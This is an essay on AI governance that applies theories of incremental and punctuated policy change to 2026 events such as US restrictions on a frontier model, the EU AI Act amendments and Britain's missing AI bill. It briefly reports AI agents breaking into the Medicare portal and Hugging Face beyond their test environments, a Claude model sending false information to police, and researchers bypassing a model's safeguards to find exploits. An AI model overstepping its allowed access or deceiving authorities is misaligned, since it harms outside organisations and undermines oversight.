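Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all those it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Bailey's article for the American Enterprise Institute, *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), makes the same point. It adds that weeks later the government had not officially explained either the restriction or its removal.

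If Anthropic and Bailey are right, one vivid report about a famous model outweighed the evidence that the model's abilities in this case were not new, which is very close to what Jones and Baumgartner describe. The size of the response also fits their account. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, call the order the most significant American intervention in an AI company up to then. The request to OpenAI was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials may have had better reasons than the ones they gave, but outsiders can't check them because they haven't been published.

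The speed fits the theory less well. In the theory, bursts are large because action is difficult and pressure builds up behind the obstacles. The Commerce Department faced hardly any obstacles, since it could act by letter without a vote. It could reverse its decision just as easily, and did so after 18 days. In June, the department seems to have used a powerful tool to react strongly to a single report, rather than responding to years of accumulated pressure.

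### What the burst left behind

Lifting the restrictions did not fully restore the earlier situation. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to major new models and an improved filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

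The White House said it had met the August deadline but wouldn't disclose the framework's contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. Officials reject that description. When reporters wrote in July that GPT-5.6 had a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). Even so, a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for 18 days may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review.

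Whether the review becomes binding may depend on a slower political process. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes advocates who immediately urged Congress to make it mandatory. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two earlier voluntary schemes. A cybersecurity framework that began with a 2013 executive order became mandatory for federal agencies in 2017, after officials had matched yearly audits of agencies to it and then made agencies' technology budgets depend partly on compliance. President Barack Obama's 2012 privacy principles were meant for private companies, over which the government had no such leverage, and no member of Congress sponsored a 2015 draft law to enforce them.

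The cybersecurity case is a good example of the steady adjustment Lindblom expected, and it took only four years. But the mandate covered federal agencies, and the framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure. The federal government can similarly set conditions when it buys AI, which gives it some influence over developers who want contracts but doesn't oblige any of them to submit a model for review.

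### Sputnik and September 11

Watney's examples of bursts are much larger than anything in June 2026. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year the United States had created NASA and the defence research agency now called DARPA, and passed the National Defense Education Act. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in about six weeks and voted to create the Department of Homeland Security the following year. Watney also dates most of America's modern biosecurity system to the short period after the anthrax letters of 2001.

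In all of these cases Congress passed laws and paid for new organisations. NASA soon had employees, contractors and members of Congress with facilities in their districts, all of whom would have objected to closing it. The June restrictions had hardly any such defenders, and plenty of customers wanted them gone. The more useful comparison may be that Sputnik hurt nobody. It mattered because a rival had visibly done something Americans had assumed they would do first.

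### Incidents without a burst

No federal law followed the AI incidents that came to light in the second half of 2026, nor did anything on the scale of the June restrictions, even though the incidents seemed at first like the sort of warnings that should add up to a burst of change. OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal and Hugging Face, and a Claude model sent false information to the Philadelphia police. In these cases AI systems had actually done something wrong, whereas the concern in June was about what somebody might do with one.

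Timing is probably part of the reason. Companies disclosed the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents almost three months after they happened, when there was no longer anything to stop. The harm was also hard to picture because an intrusion into a statistics portal produces no photographs like those from Abu Ghraib, and few Americans have reason to think about Australian health data.

The concern in June also fit the government's existing priorities and powers. Officials already saw advanced AI as a matter of national security, and a department could restrict foreigners' access on its own. An agent that misbehaves during its developer's own testing raises different questions, such as who should inspect the developer, and a lasting answer probably needs Congress. Liu describes federal AI bills as stuck in partisan conflict. The AI Civil Rights Act, for example, was first introduced in 2024 and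 still hadn't had a floor vote by September 2026.

President Trump was clearly paying attention to AI that autumn, but his position moved back and forth. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Reuters reported that he told reporters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails so long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

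Small responses may also have relieved some of the pressure. In the last of Jones and Baumgartner's simulations, bursts of change get smaller as partial responses get larger. The state laws, Anthropic's commitments and the unpublished framework are all partial responses, and each gives a worried legislator a reason to wait. This is good if the measures work, but if they mostly reassure people, the problem will keep growing while legislators feel less pressure to solve it.

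Pressure may still be building, but that explanation can account for any quiet period, however long. Jones and Baumgartner's theory predicts the pattern of many decisions over decades, so one calm autumn is very little evidence for or against it. A steady run of moderate federal laws on frontier AI, each amending the last, would be real evidence against the forecast of bursts, but there is no sign of this yet.

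### Whether global rules need a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to international rules in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House. They argue that governments don't lack foresight, but the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it wants to, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Better-designed summits won't change either position, but a crisis might, because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens those who would normally block them and makes inaction look harmful.

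Their precedents include the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to international agreements on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. The WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 strengthened national cyber authorities. They also discuss COVID-19, where the global response was disjointed. They do not call crises desirable. In their view, crises often produce governance "of some kind", and the results are better when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist.

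These cases show that a crisis can break a deadlock, but they don't show that one is necessary. Wilkinson and colleagues mostly chose crises that had led to new rules, and a fair test would also count rules that needed no disaster, such as some of those on nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came out of years of negotiation. The 1963 ban on atmospheric testing came 18 years after Hiroshima, as Watney notes, but less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, so a bad enough scare may lead to new rules even without a catastrophe.

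A scare can also push countries further apart. Americans answered Sputnik by competing harder with the Soviet Union, and a sudden Chinese lead in AI could easily have the same effect. Even the June restrictions, which involved no attack and no rival, caused a little of this division. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". They concluded that Europe needed its own AI.

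## Rules that stay the same while the technology changes

Lindblom expected policy to move in small steps, and Jones and Baumgartner expected long pauses between bursts of change, but sometimes a rule stays as it is. McConnell and ’t Hart (2019) find that their field is biased towards studying what governments do and largely neglects what they leave undone. With AI, leaving a rule alone doesn't preserve its effect, because the systems it covers keep changing.

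Lindblom noticed that policy tends to come late. In *Inquiry and Change* (1990) he compared enlightenment to a train that makes every stop but "arrives at each stop late". The political scientist Michael Atkinson replied in *Lindblom's lament* (2011) that the pull of the status quo was to blame, rather than small steps. That pull comes partly from human psychology and partly from the way institutions divide power.

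### Why officials leave a rule alone

Most people won't bet $10 on a coin toss if they stand to win less than $30. Atkinson takes this from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Nearly any rule change takes something from somebody, so an official who judged reforms the way people judge that bet would reject a reform whose gains were twice its losses.

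People also judge harm they cause by acting as worse than harm they allow by doing nothing. Many parents would leave a child unvaccinated even when the disease kills 10 in 10,000 children and the vaccine kills fewer than 5. Having to justify a decision can strengthen this bias. In one experiment, people who had to do so resisted releasing a drug with lethal side effects even if it would save more lives than it took. Similarly, an official who rewrites an AI testing rule shortly before an accident will have to explain the change, while one who left the old rule in place can say that the company complied with it.

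Atkinson warns against extrapolating too far from laboratory findings. The American restrictions of June 2026 show that officials can act within days when a vivid report makes inaction look like a choice.

Uncertainty about who will lose can block a reform that most people would support once it was in place. Suppose 100 companies vote on a common testing standard that would help 60 of them and hurt the other 40 by the same amount. Forty companies know they would gain, so they vote yes. The other 60 know only that 20 of them would gain and 40 would lose. Each of them has a two-in-three chance of losing, so they all vote no and the standard fails by 60 votes to 40.

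### Veto points

A veto point is a stage at which somebody can stop a change. Suppose three bodies must all approve any change to an AI law, and on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10 they prefer 3, 5 and 8. If the law is anywhere between 3 and 8, any change moves it further from at least one body's preference, so that body will veto it. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. A law at 2 can move, but only as far as 4, because the body that prefers 3 would rather keep 2 than accept anything stricter than 4. Adding a fourth body that prefers 9 would extend the gridlock interval to between 3 and 9.

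The political scientist George Tsebelis, whose work Atkinson uses, concludes that countries with many such bodies will change policy only incrementally. Lindblom complained about veto points too, but he never built them into his theory. Atkinson thinks Lindblom therefore couldn't explain why some governments act boldly while others can't make even small corrections.

### Drift and layering

A policy's operation or effect can change although its structure hardly does, which Jacob Hacker (2004) calls drift in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*. His main example comes from a law on employee benefits that Congress passed in 1974. A minor clause, which almost nobody noticed, exempted from state regulation the health plans that employers financed directly. Companies then rushed to set up such plans, and the clause increasingly thwarted states that wanted to help people without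 insurance. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

So drift can be a strategy as well as an oversight. People who benefit from an outdated rule only need to block updates to it, which attracts much less attention than proposing a repeal.

Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones or alongside them. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, give the example of European pensions. Social Democrats prevented conservatives from dismantling public pensions but couldn't stop them from adding voluntary ones, which conservatives hoped would matter more in the long run. Officials can also put an unchanged rule to a new use, which Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. Italy did this when it applied its privacy law to ChatGPT.

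### When an outdated law breaks a deadlock

Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, ask what happens when a law's fit with the world gets worse for everybody. They separate such decay from the kind of drift that hurts some people and helps others. When inflation erodes a minimum wage, employers gain what workers lose, so employers' representatives have no reason to agree to an update. When cars began killing children in American cities, everyone agreed that traffic law had to change. (The new rules favoured drivers over pedestrians, because drivers had more power.)

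In their model, one side drafts a law and the other can only accept or reject it. Every law has a position x, about which they disagree, and a quality q, which both want as high as possible. Quality is 0 when the law fits the world perfectly, and it falls by λ for each year without an update. In the simplest version, the side that accepts or rejects has a satisfaction of

u = −αx² + q

so its favourite position is x = 0, and α measures how much it minds moving away from there.

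Suppose α is 1, the law starts at 0 and the drafter would like it to be at 3. Without decay the law stays at 0 forever. Now suppose its quality falls by 1 point a year. After a year, the approving side loses 1 point if it keeps the decayed law. It also loses 1 point if it accepts a fully repaired law at position 1. The drafter offers that repair and gets it. Repeated over time, this gives

x(t) = √(λt/α)

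until the law reaches the drafter's favourite position. It gets to 1 after one year, 2 after four years and 3 after nine. If quality falls by 4 points a year instead, the law reaches 3 in two and a quarter years. Faster decay therefore ends the deadlock sooner, but it also gives more power to whoever writes the repair.

That power can make people refuse repairs that would help them. In a variation of the model where one position works much better than the others, a far-sighted approver rejects that position even though it is better for them than the present law, because once the law moved there, the next round of decay would force further concessions. A supporter of the EU's AI Act could oppose a sensible amendment for the same reason.

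Callander and Martin acknowledge that real lawmakers let some decay build up before revising a law, because proposals take time and effort. A separate calculation shows what this could mean for AI. Suppose each revision takes effort worth 8 points, and an outdated law does harm at a yearly rate that starts at 0 and rises by 1 point a year. Revising every four years then minimizes the combined effort and harm. If the rate of harm rises by 4 points a year, the best interval falls to two years. Lawmakers then revise the law twice as often, but it is still, on average, twice as far out of date.

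Hidden information also causes delay. If the approving side learns about a rule's decay first, the drafter must guess how large a concession to ask for. It may ask for too much when the decay is slight, and the other side then rejects the repair. Slow problems therefore accumulate while sudden ones get a quick response. This produces the pauses and bursts that Jones and Baumgartner attributed to limited attention, even when attention is not limited. If the drafter learns first, its proposals always pass. With AI, a developer often knows before either side, as OpenAI did about the Medicare breach.

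Whether an outdated AI law gets revised depends less on how quickly it became outdated than on whom it now harms. A law that no longer works for developers, regulators or the public should be fairly easy to reopen. A gap that endangers the public but suits developers is more like a minimum wage eroded by inflation, and faster technical progress will widen it without creating agreement to close it.

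### How the AI Act acquired a second part

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI mainly by its use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most of the rest alone. A general-purpose model that could screen applicants, write software and discuss a medical diagnosis didn't fit this scheme, so the draft was out of date before it became law.

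The European Parliament and the member states responded by layering. They kept the categories of use and added separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change that number without a new law, which guards against one kind of drift but not the kind in which models become more dangerous with the same amount of computing.

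The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, changed some of the start dates.

| Provision | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
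| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### The case for postponement

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the Commission's proposal for the amendment to 19 November 2025. The amendment became law 250 days later, whereas the original Act had taken almost 1,200. The Centre for Future Generations had expected the Act to be difficult to amend, but an approaching deadline gave this amendment an unusual advantage. Without it, most of the high-risk duties would have started automatically on 2 August, six days after it became law. Blocking an amendment normally preserves the present situation, but anyone tempted to block this one had to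 consider that those duties would then begin.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, defends the delay. It says that the technical standards the Act relies on to tell companies how to meet its general duties were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking whether products comply. It says this made the burden "heavier than expected", and that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. On this view, a company would have had to guess what compliance meant, build systems to match the guess and perhaps rebuild them once the standards appeared. The preamble also says that experience with the parts of the Act already in force can inform the rest, and that the changes don't reduce the protection the Act is meant to provide.

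Much of this is persuasive, and Lindblom would have recognised the appeal to experience. But the claim about protection is true only of the final rules. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system in early 2027 won't have the protections that were due to take effect in August 2026.

The negotiators also disagreed about how to delay. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission wanted the duties to begin six or twelve months after it had confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. Tying the start to readiness would have spared companies from guessing how to comply, but it would also have rewarded anyone who slowed the standards down. Fixed dates avoid that incentive, though legislators could postpone them again.

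Another clause could exempt older systems from the rules well beyond the new dates. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties take effect, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then perhaps to delay improvements.

### What else the negotiators changed

The Omnibus fits the decay model in one respect. It addressed missing standards, which were a problem for nearly everyone, but it also made other changes. It moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and safety rules for AI in machines will come through machinery law instead. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes this move to lobbying by German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the companies Siemens and ASML. The model fits less well in another respect, because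 Parliament and the Council could rewrite the Commission's text, not just accept or reject it.

The changes weakened a duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to support the development of that understanding, and needn't guarantee any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, is therefore not quite right that nothing already in force was rolled back.

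By contrast, legislators did ban nudification apps, which make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. This is another case of layering, since they added the ban to a list of prohibited practices that they otherwise kept. The abuse had spread after they wrote the original list, and hardly anyone would publicly defend it, so this was much closer to shared decay than to a contest between winners and losers.

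The ban is also partly protected against becoming outdated. It covers apps made to produce such images and general tools that foreseeably produce them without adequate safeguards. Under the preamble, adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, so the law will require better safeguards as the technology improves, without any change to its wording. Callander and Martin call such laws self-correcting and cite American Social Security payments, which rise with inflation. They consider them of limited use because lawmakers rarely know in advance what will change. The phrase "state of the art" avoids this problem because it doesn't specify the changes, but it leads to more arguments about what the law requires.

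### The research exemption

The most important unchanged part of the Act may be its exemption for research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. When the Commission drafted the Act, it was reasonable to assume that a laboratory experiment would stay in the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers. By then, the same exemption might cover activities that were much more dangerous to outsiders.

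Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies can argue that they were testing, and that the Act exempts testing before release. One reply is that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and that breaking into somebody else's server happens in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave the test environment. A better reply may be that the exemption ends with release. If GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, was already on the European market at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for that model than for the unreleased prototype.

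Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked them for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor people's use of the models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December, but *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision may slip into January. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, which may give the companies a second defence even though the duties had applied for almost a year.

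The dispute is also a small test of the theories of drift. The Act is hard to amend, but the exemption is open to interpretation. Under those conditions, Hacker expects conversion, in which officials reinterpret the existing text to cover the new problem. Mahoney and Thelen expect drift, because people who can block a new law can often block a reinterpretation too.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was created in 1964 with very weak powers, largely by design. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and judges read the law broadly enough to turn it into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The AI Office could try to stretch its rules in the same way, but European judges would make the final decision. If they accept the companies' reading, only an amendment can close the gap. Developers could then keep the gap open just by blocking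 an amendment, as the American employers with their own health plans can.

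## Whether partial, reactive adjustment is the likely default

Judges may close the gap in the AI Act, legislators may amend the Act, or the gap may stay open for years. A theory that fits all three outcomes does not predict which one will happen. To work as forecasts, "muddling through" and competing theories must each rule something out. The table gives five predictions for the next major AI measure.

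| Model | Size | Trigger | Delay | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive planning | Large, in one general law | A finished study of the risks | Years, on a published timetable | All the main risks and developers |
| Steady incrementalism | A small change to an existing rule | A complaint, or experience with the last rule | Months to two years, then another change | One defect at a time |
| Punctuated change | Large | A shock that captures officials' attention | A long wait, then days or months | Whatever the shock was about |
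| Drift | None, or a postponement | No event is enough | Indefinite | The rule achieves less each year as AI changes |
| State takeover or negotiated halt | Very large, since governments run or stop the leading projects | Leaders decide that AI threatens the state itself | Short, once they agree | A few developers, perhaps in several countries |

Comprehensive planning has a poor record so far. The EU came closest with the AI Act, but legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before it passed, and they later postponed much of the original plan. China dropped a general law on AI from its 2025 legislative plan.

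Steady incrementalism fits the evidence better. China kept reusing its registry and labels, Illinois copied two other states and added audits, and the Digital Omnibus changed some dates and a few clauses. American policy on federal agencies' own use of AI fits less well, because the 2025 memorandum undid part of the 2024 one.

The best evidence for punctuated change is the American restrictions of June 2026, which were large, sudden and aimed at a single problem, though they lasted only 18 days. The break-ins at the Medicare portal and Hugging Face are evidence against it, because neither shock led to a burst of policy change. Drift explains the AI Act's research exemption and Congress's inaction on frontier models, but not the three state laws.

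No government has taken over a frontier developer or negotiated a halt. The June directive briefly removed two products from the market, and Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model by six weeks, but both were far smaller steps. The lack of a takeover or halt so far is weak evidence that neither will happen, since most people who predict one expect it in response to more capable AI than today's.

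A mixture of models fits the cases better than any single one. Officials make small adjustments when they can amend an existing rule, change policy abruptly when one department can act alone, and let existing policy fall out of date when the problem needs a new national law.

### Von Neumann's forecast

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, predicted in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that a crisis over technology would grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. He argued that faster machines had so far mostly let people operate over larger areas, because human habits and reaction times set the pace of most activities, but that those areas had now reached the size of the planet. In nuclear war, he added, even a minor invention might be decisive before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

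In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann rejected the obvious master plans and concluded that the remaining safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought military secrecy would last perhaps five years, and that any separation between useful and harmful research would probably dissolve within ten. A ban on dangerous technologies would have to be worldwide, but an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts. He thought abolishing war was a fine idea, but the revulsion that followed the First World War had lasted only twenty years. He also thought that the world would need new political forms and that most first guesses about them would be wrong.

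This was a very good forecast of how governments would act. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, set up the Moscow–Washington hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, and agreed on the first limits on American and Soviet missiles in 1972. Each step dealt with part of the problem. Watney, who took his essay's title from von Neumann's phrase, says these institutions took a quarter of a century to assemble. He thinks some of the steps went too far, because they made nuclear power almost impossible to build for a generation.

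Many of the small decisions were wrong. The world had fewer than 3,000 nuclear warheads in 1955 and about 70,000 in 1986. Nobody planned that total. The superpowers kept adjusting to each other without a coordinator, and countries that would have suffered from a war between them had little say.

The system also came close to failing. Watney counts at least two occasions when avoiding nuclear war depended on the judgment of a single Soviet officer. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by some accounts, Vasily Arkhipov talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Governments had by then spent almost thirty years building institutions, but none of them could have helped in the few minutes Petrov had.

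Nuclear weapons resemble advanced AI in the ways that matter for bargaining. A few rivals lead, they work partly in secret, the same knowledge has peaceful and military uses, and each fears that its own restraint will benefit the others. So the nuclear record is good evidence that rival governments will negotiate over AI piecemeal and leave large gaps.

The nuclear precedent is much poorer evidence about timing. Inspectors can count reactors and weigh uranium, but a thief can copy a model's weights onto a hard drive. Governments owned the bombs from the start, whereas companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them. A test ban written in 1963 still made sense twenty years later because the thing it banned had not changed. And von Neumann's observation about human reaction times no longer holds when AI agents do the work, since they can do it faster.

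### COVID-19

The pandemic tested institutions against a threat that doubled in days. Britain's first response is one of the best documented.

| Date | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | 0 |
| 23 January 2020 | China locks down Wuhan | 23 |
| 31 January | Britain confirms its first cases | 31 |
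| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown | 69 |
| 16 March | The British government advises people to avoid non-essential contact | 76 |
| 23 March | It orders them to stay at home | 83 |
| 2 December | British regulators authorise a vaccine | 337 |

In mid-March the government's scientific advisers thought infections were doubling every five or six days, but they were probably doubling every three or four. Over two weeks, infections grow roughly sixteenfold at the faster rate and sixfold at the slower one, so officials were already late when they believed they were acting in good time.

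Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic reported in November 2025 that locking down one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions. Unchecked growth at the March rate would have doubled infections about twice in a week, which would suggest an even larger reduction, but people had begun to stay at home before the government ordered them to. The inquiry also thought that earlier, milder measures might have made a compulsory lockdown unnecessary, which supports taking small steps if they are taken early.

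Once the government acted, it took about a week to close schools, shut most shops and promise to pay much of the wages of people who couldn't work. The vaccine took less than eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome. After the first closures, the government spent more than a year tightening and loosening restrictions and making regional exceptions. The response in March 2020 fits the model of punctuated change well, but most of what followed was muddling through. Lasting international reform was slower still. Countries adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, and they left the rules on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens for later.

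Counted in doublings instead of days, legislators working on AI have more time than health ministers had in 2020. Britain took 52 days to go from its first confirmed Covid cases to a lockdown, or about 15 doublings at the March rate. At METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling, the length of tasks the best AI models can complete would take more than five years to double 15 times. The AI Act went from proposal to law in about nine such doublings.

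Governments have worse instruments for responding to AI than they had for the pandemic, though. Hospital admissions rose along with infections, and anyone could count them, whereas the length of the tasks AI can complete has no such link to harm. Health ministries already had quarantine powers, epidemiologists and a century of experience. Nearly everyone also agreed that there should be less of the virus, and no government will find that kind of agreement about AI, which has customers and investors.

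### Who expects what

In late 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that substantial regulation would come by default, contrary to the many stories about AI catastrophe in which society ignores the warnings. He pointed out that President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI and Britain had hosted a safety summit, though AI had so far done very little damage. He expected rules to become stricter and broader as systems became more powerful, and he worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about having none. He also estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

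Barnett was right about attention. State legislators have proposed many AI bills, and China, the EU and three US states now have binding rules for at least some general-purpose models. But the steady tightening hasn't happened at the federal level. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In mid-June, a tracker of selected federal AI legislation from the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

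His worry about badly aimed rules looks more justified, given how little evidence the government offered for the June restrictions. It is too early to judge the forecast for 2035. The closest American law comes to what it predicts is the duty in three states to report dangerous deception by a model, which only helps if someone has looked for deception.

Watney's forecast of chaotic iteration interrupted by bursts of larger change fits these events better than Barnett's steady tightening. It is also harder to refute, because almost any history includes both small and large changes. Watney estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would need about $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's own AI plan, and he sees essentially no downside to funding it. He attributes its lack of money mainly to inertia, other priorities and low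 political salience, so a government may fail to take even a small step that hardly anyone opposes.

Others expect governments to fall further behind. A New York Times report of September 2026, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, drew on more than 20 interviews and found one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. Two members of Congress from different parties had drafted a bill on safety testing in April, but five months later it had stalled. Another member proposed a kill-switch law after the Hugging Face break-in but couldn't find enough support. The chairman of the responsible House committee didn't expect a vote on AI legislation until 2027. The European Commission's AI safety unit had about 40 people.

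Expert panels have been pessimistic too. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American specialists over three rounds in early 2025. The specialists thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years, and they considered most options less feasible by the end than at the start. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on states and voluntary measures, which is roughly what happened. But the panel also ranked mandatory audits among the least promising options, and Illinois adopted them about 17 months later.

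In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a European panel considered robust global governance of AI highly desirable but much less probable. The panel was also unsure whether the EU AI Act's risk-based approach would prove itself. Thirty-four percent thought this likely, 24 percent thought it unlikely, and the rest chose the middle of the scale.

### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain's delay in regulating AI is hard to blame on veto points, because a British government with a majority can usually pass what it likes, and Labour won a large majority in July 2024. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Within weeks of the election, the King's Speech, which sets out each session's legislation, replaced this with a promise to "seek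 to establish the appropriate legislation".

The first plan was a narrow bill requiring companies to submit large language models for evaluation. Tech Monitor reported in 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill until the next session and that it would cover copyright as well as safety. That session opened in May 2026 without an AI bill. The wider scope may have contributed to the delay, since copyright set technology companies against musicians, publishers and film-makers, who had little stake in safety testing.

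Pressure grew in the autumn as OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what their agents had done. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought this was overstated, because the law exposes developers who train on unlicensed material to lawsuits but doesn't ban developing a model. Even a ban on training in Britain would do little about models that American and Chinese companies train at home and sell to British customers.

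Meanwhile, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is layering, since the government is adding AI powers to a bill on a neighbouring subject. If the clause passes, Britain may acquire a large power over AI without ever passing an AI law.

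In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI and listed ten gaps. Officials currently have no statutory right to examine a model and no power to halt its deployment, and companies have no duty to report incidents. The country's AI Security Institute, which has an international reputation for testing models, relies on companies' cooperation.

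A cyberattack, probably carried out with AI tools, then hit the department that pays British pensions and benefits. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI, a review of every department's cyber defences and four principles for the G20 countries to agree in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions another £500 million in the Budget for testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of public services. The next day, Khan noted in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that the government still hadn't committed to new AI laws.

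More than two years after the manifesto, a government with few obstacles in Parliament had not fulfilled its main promise on AI, though it had taken small related steps. Lindblom's account of business influence fits this better than his complaint about veto points. Ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain and to keep giving the institute access to their models, and a binding law could make the companies less willing to do so.

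### Odds on American regulation

In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters about binding federal AI regulation before 2026. Their final crowd estimate was 1 percent, and they were right to be doubtful, as Congress passed no qualifying law.

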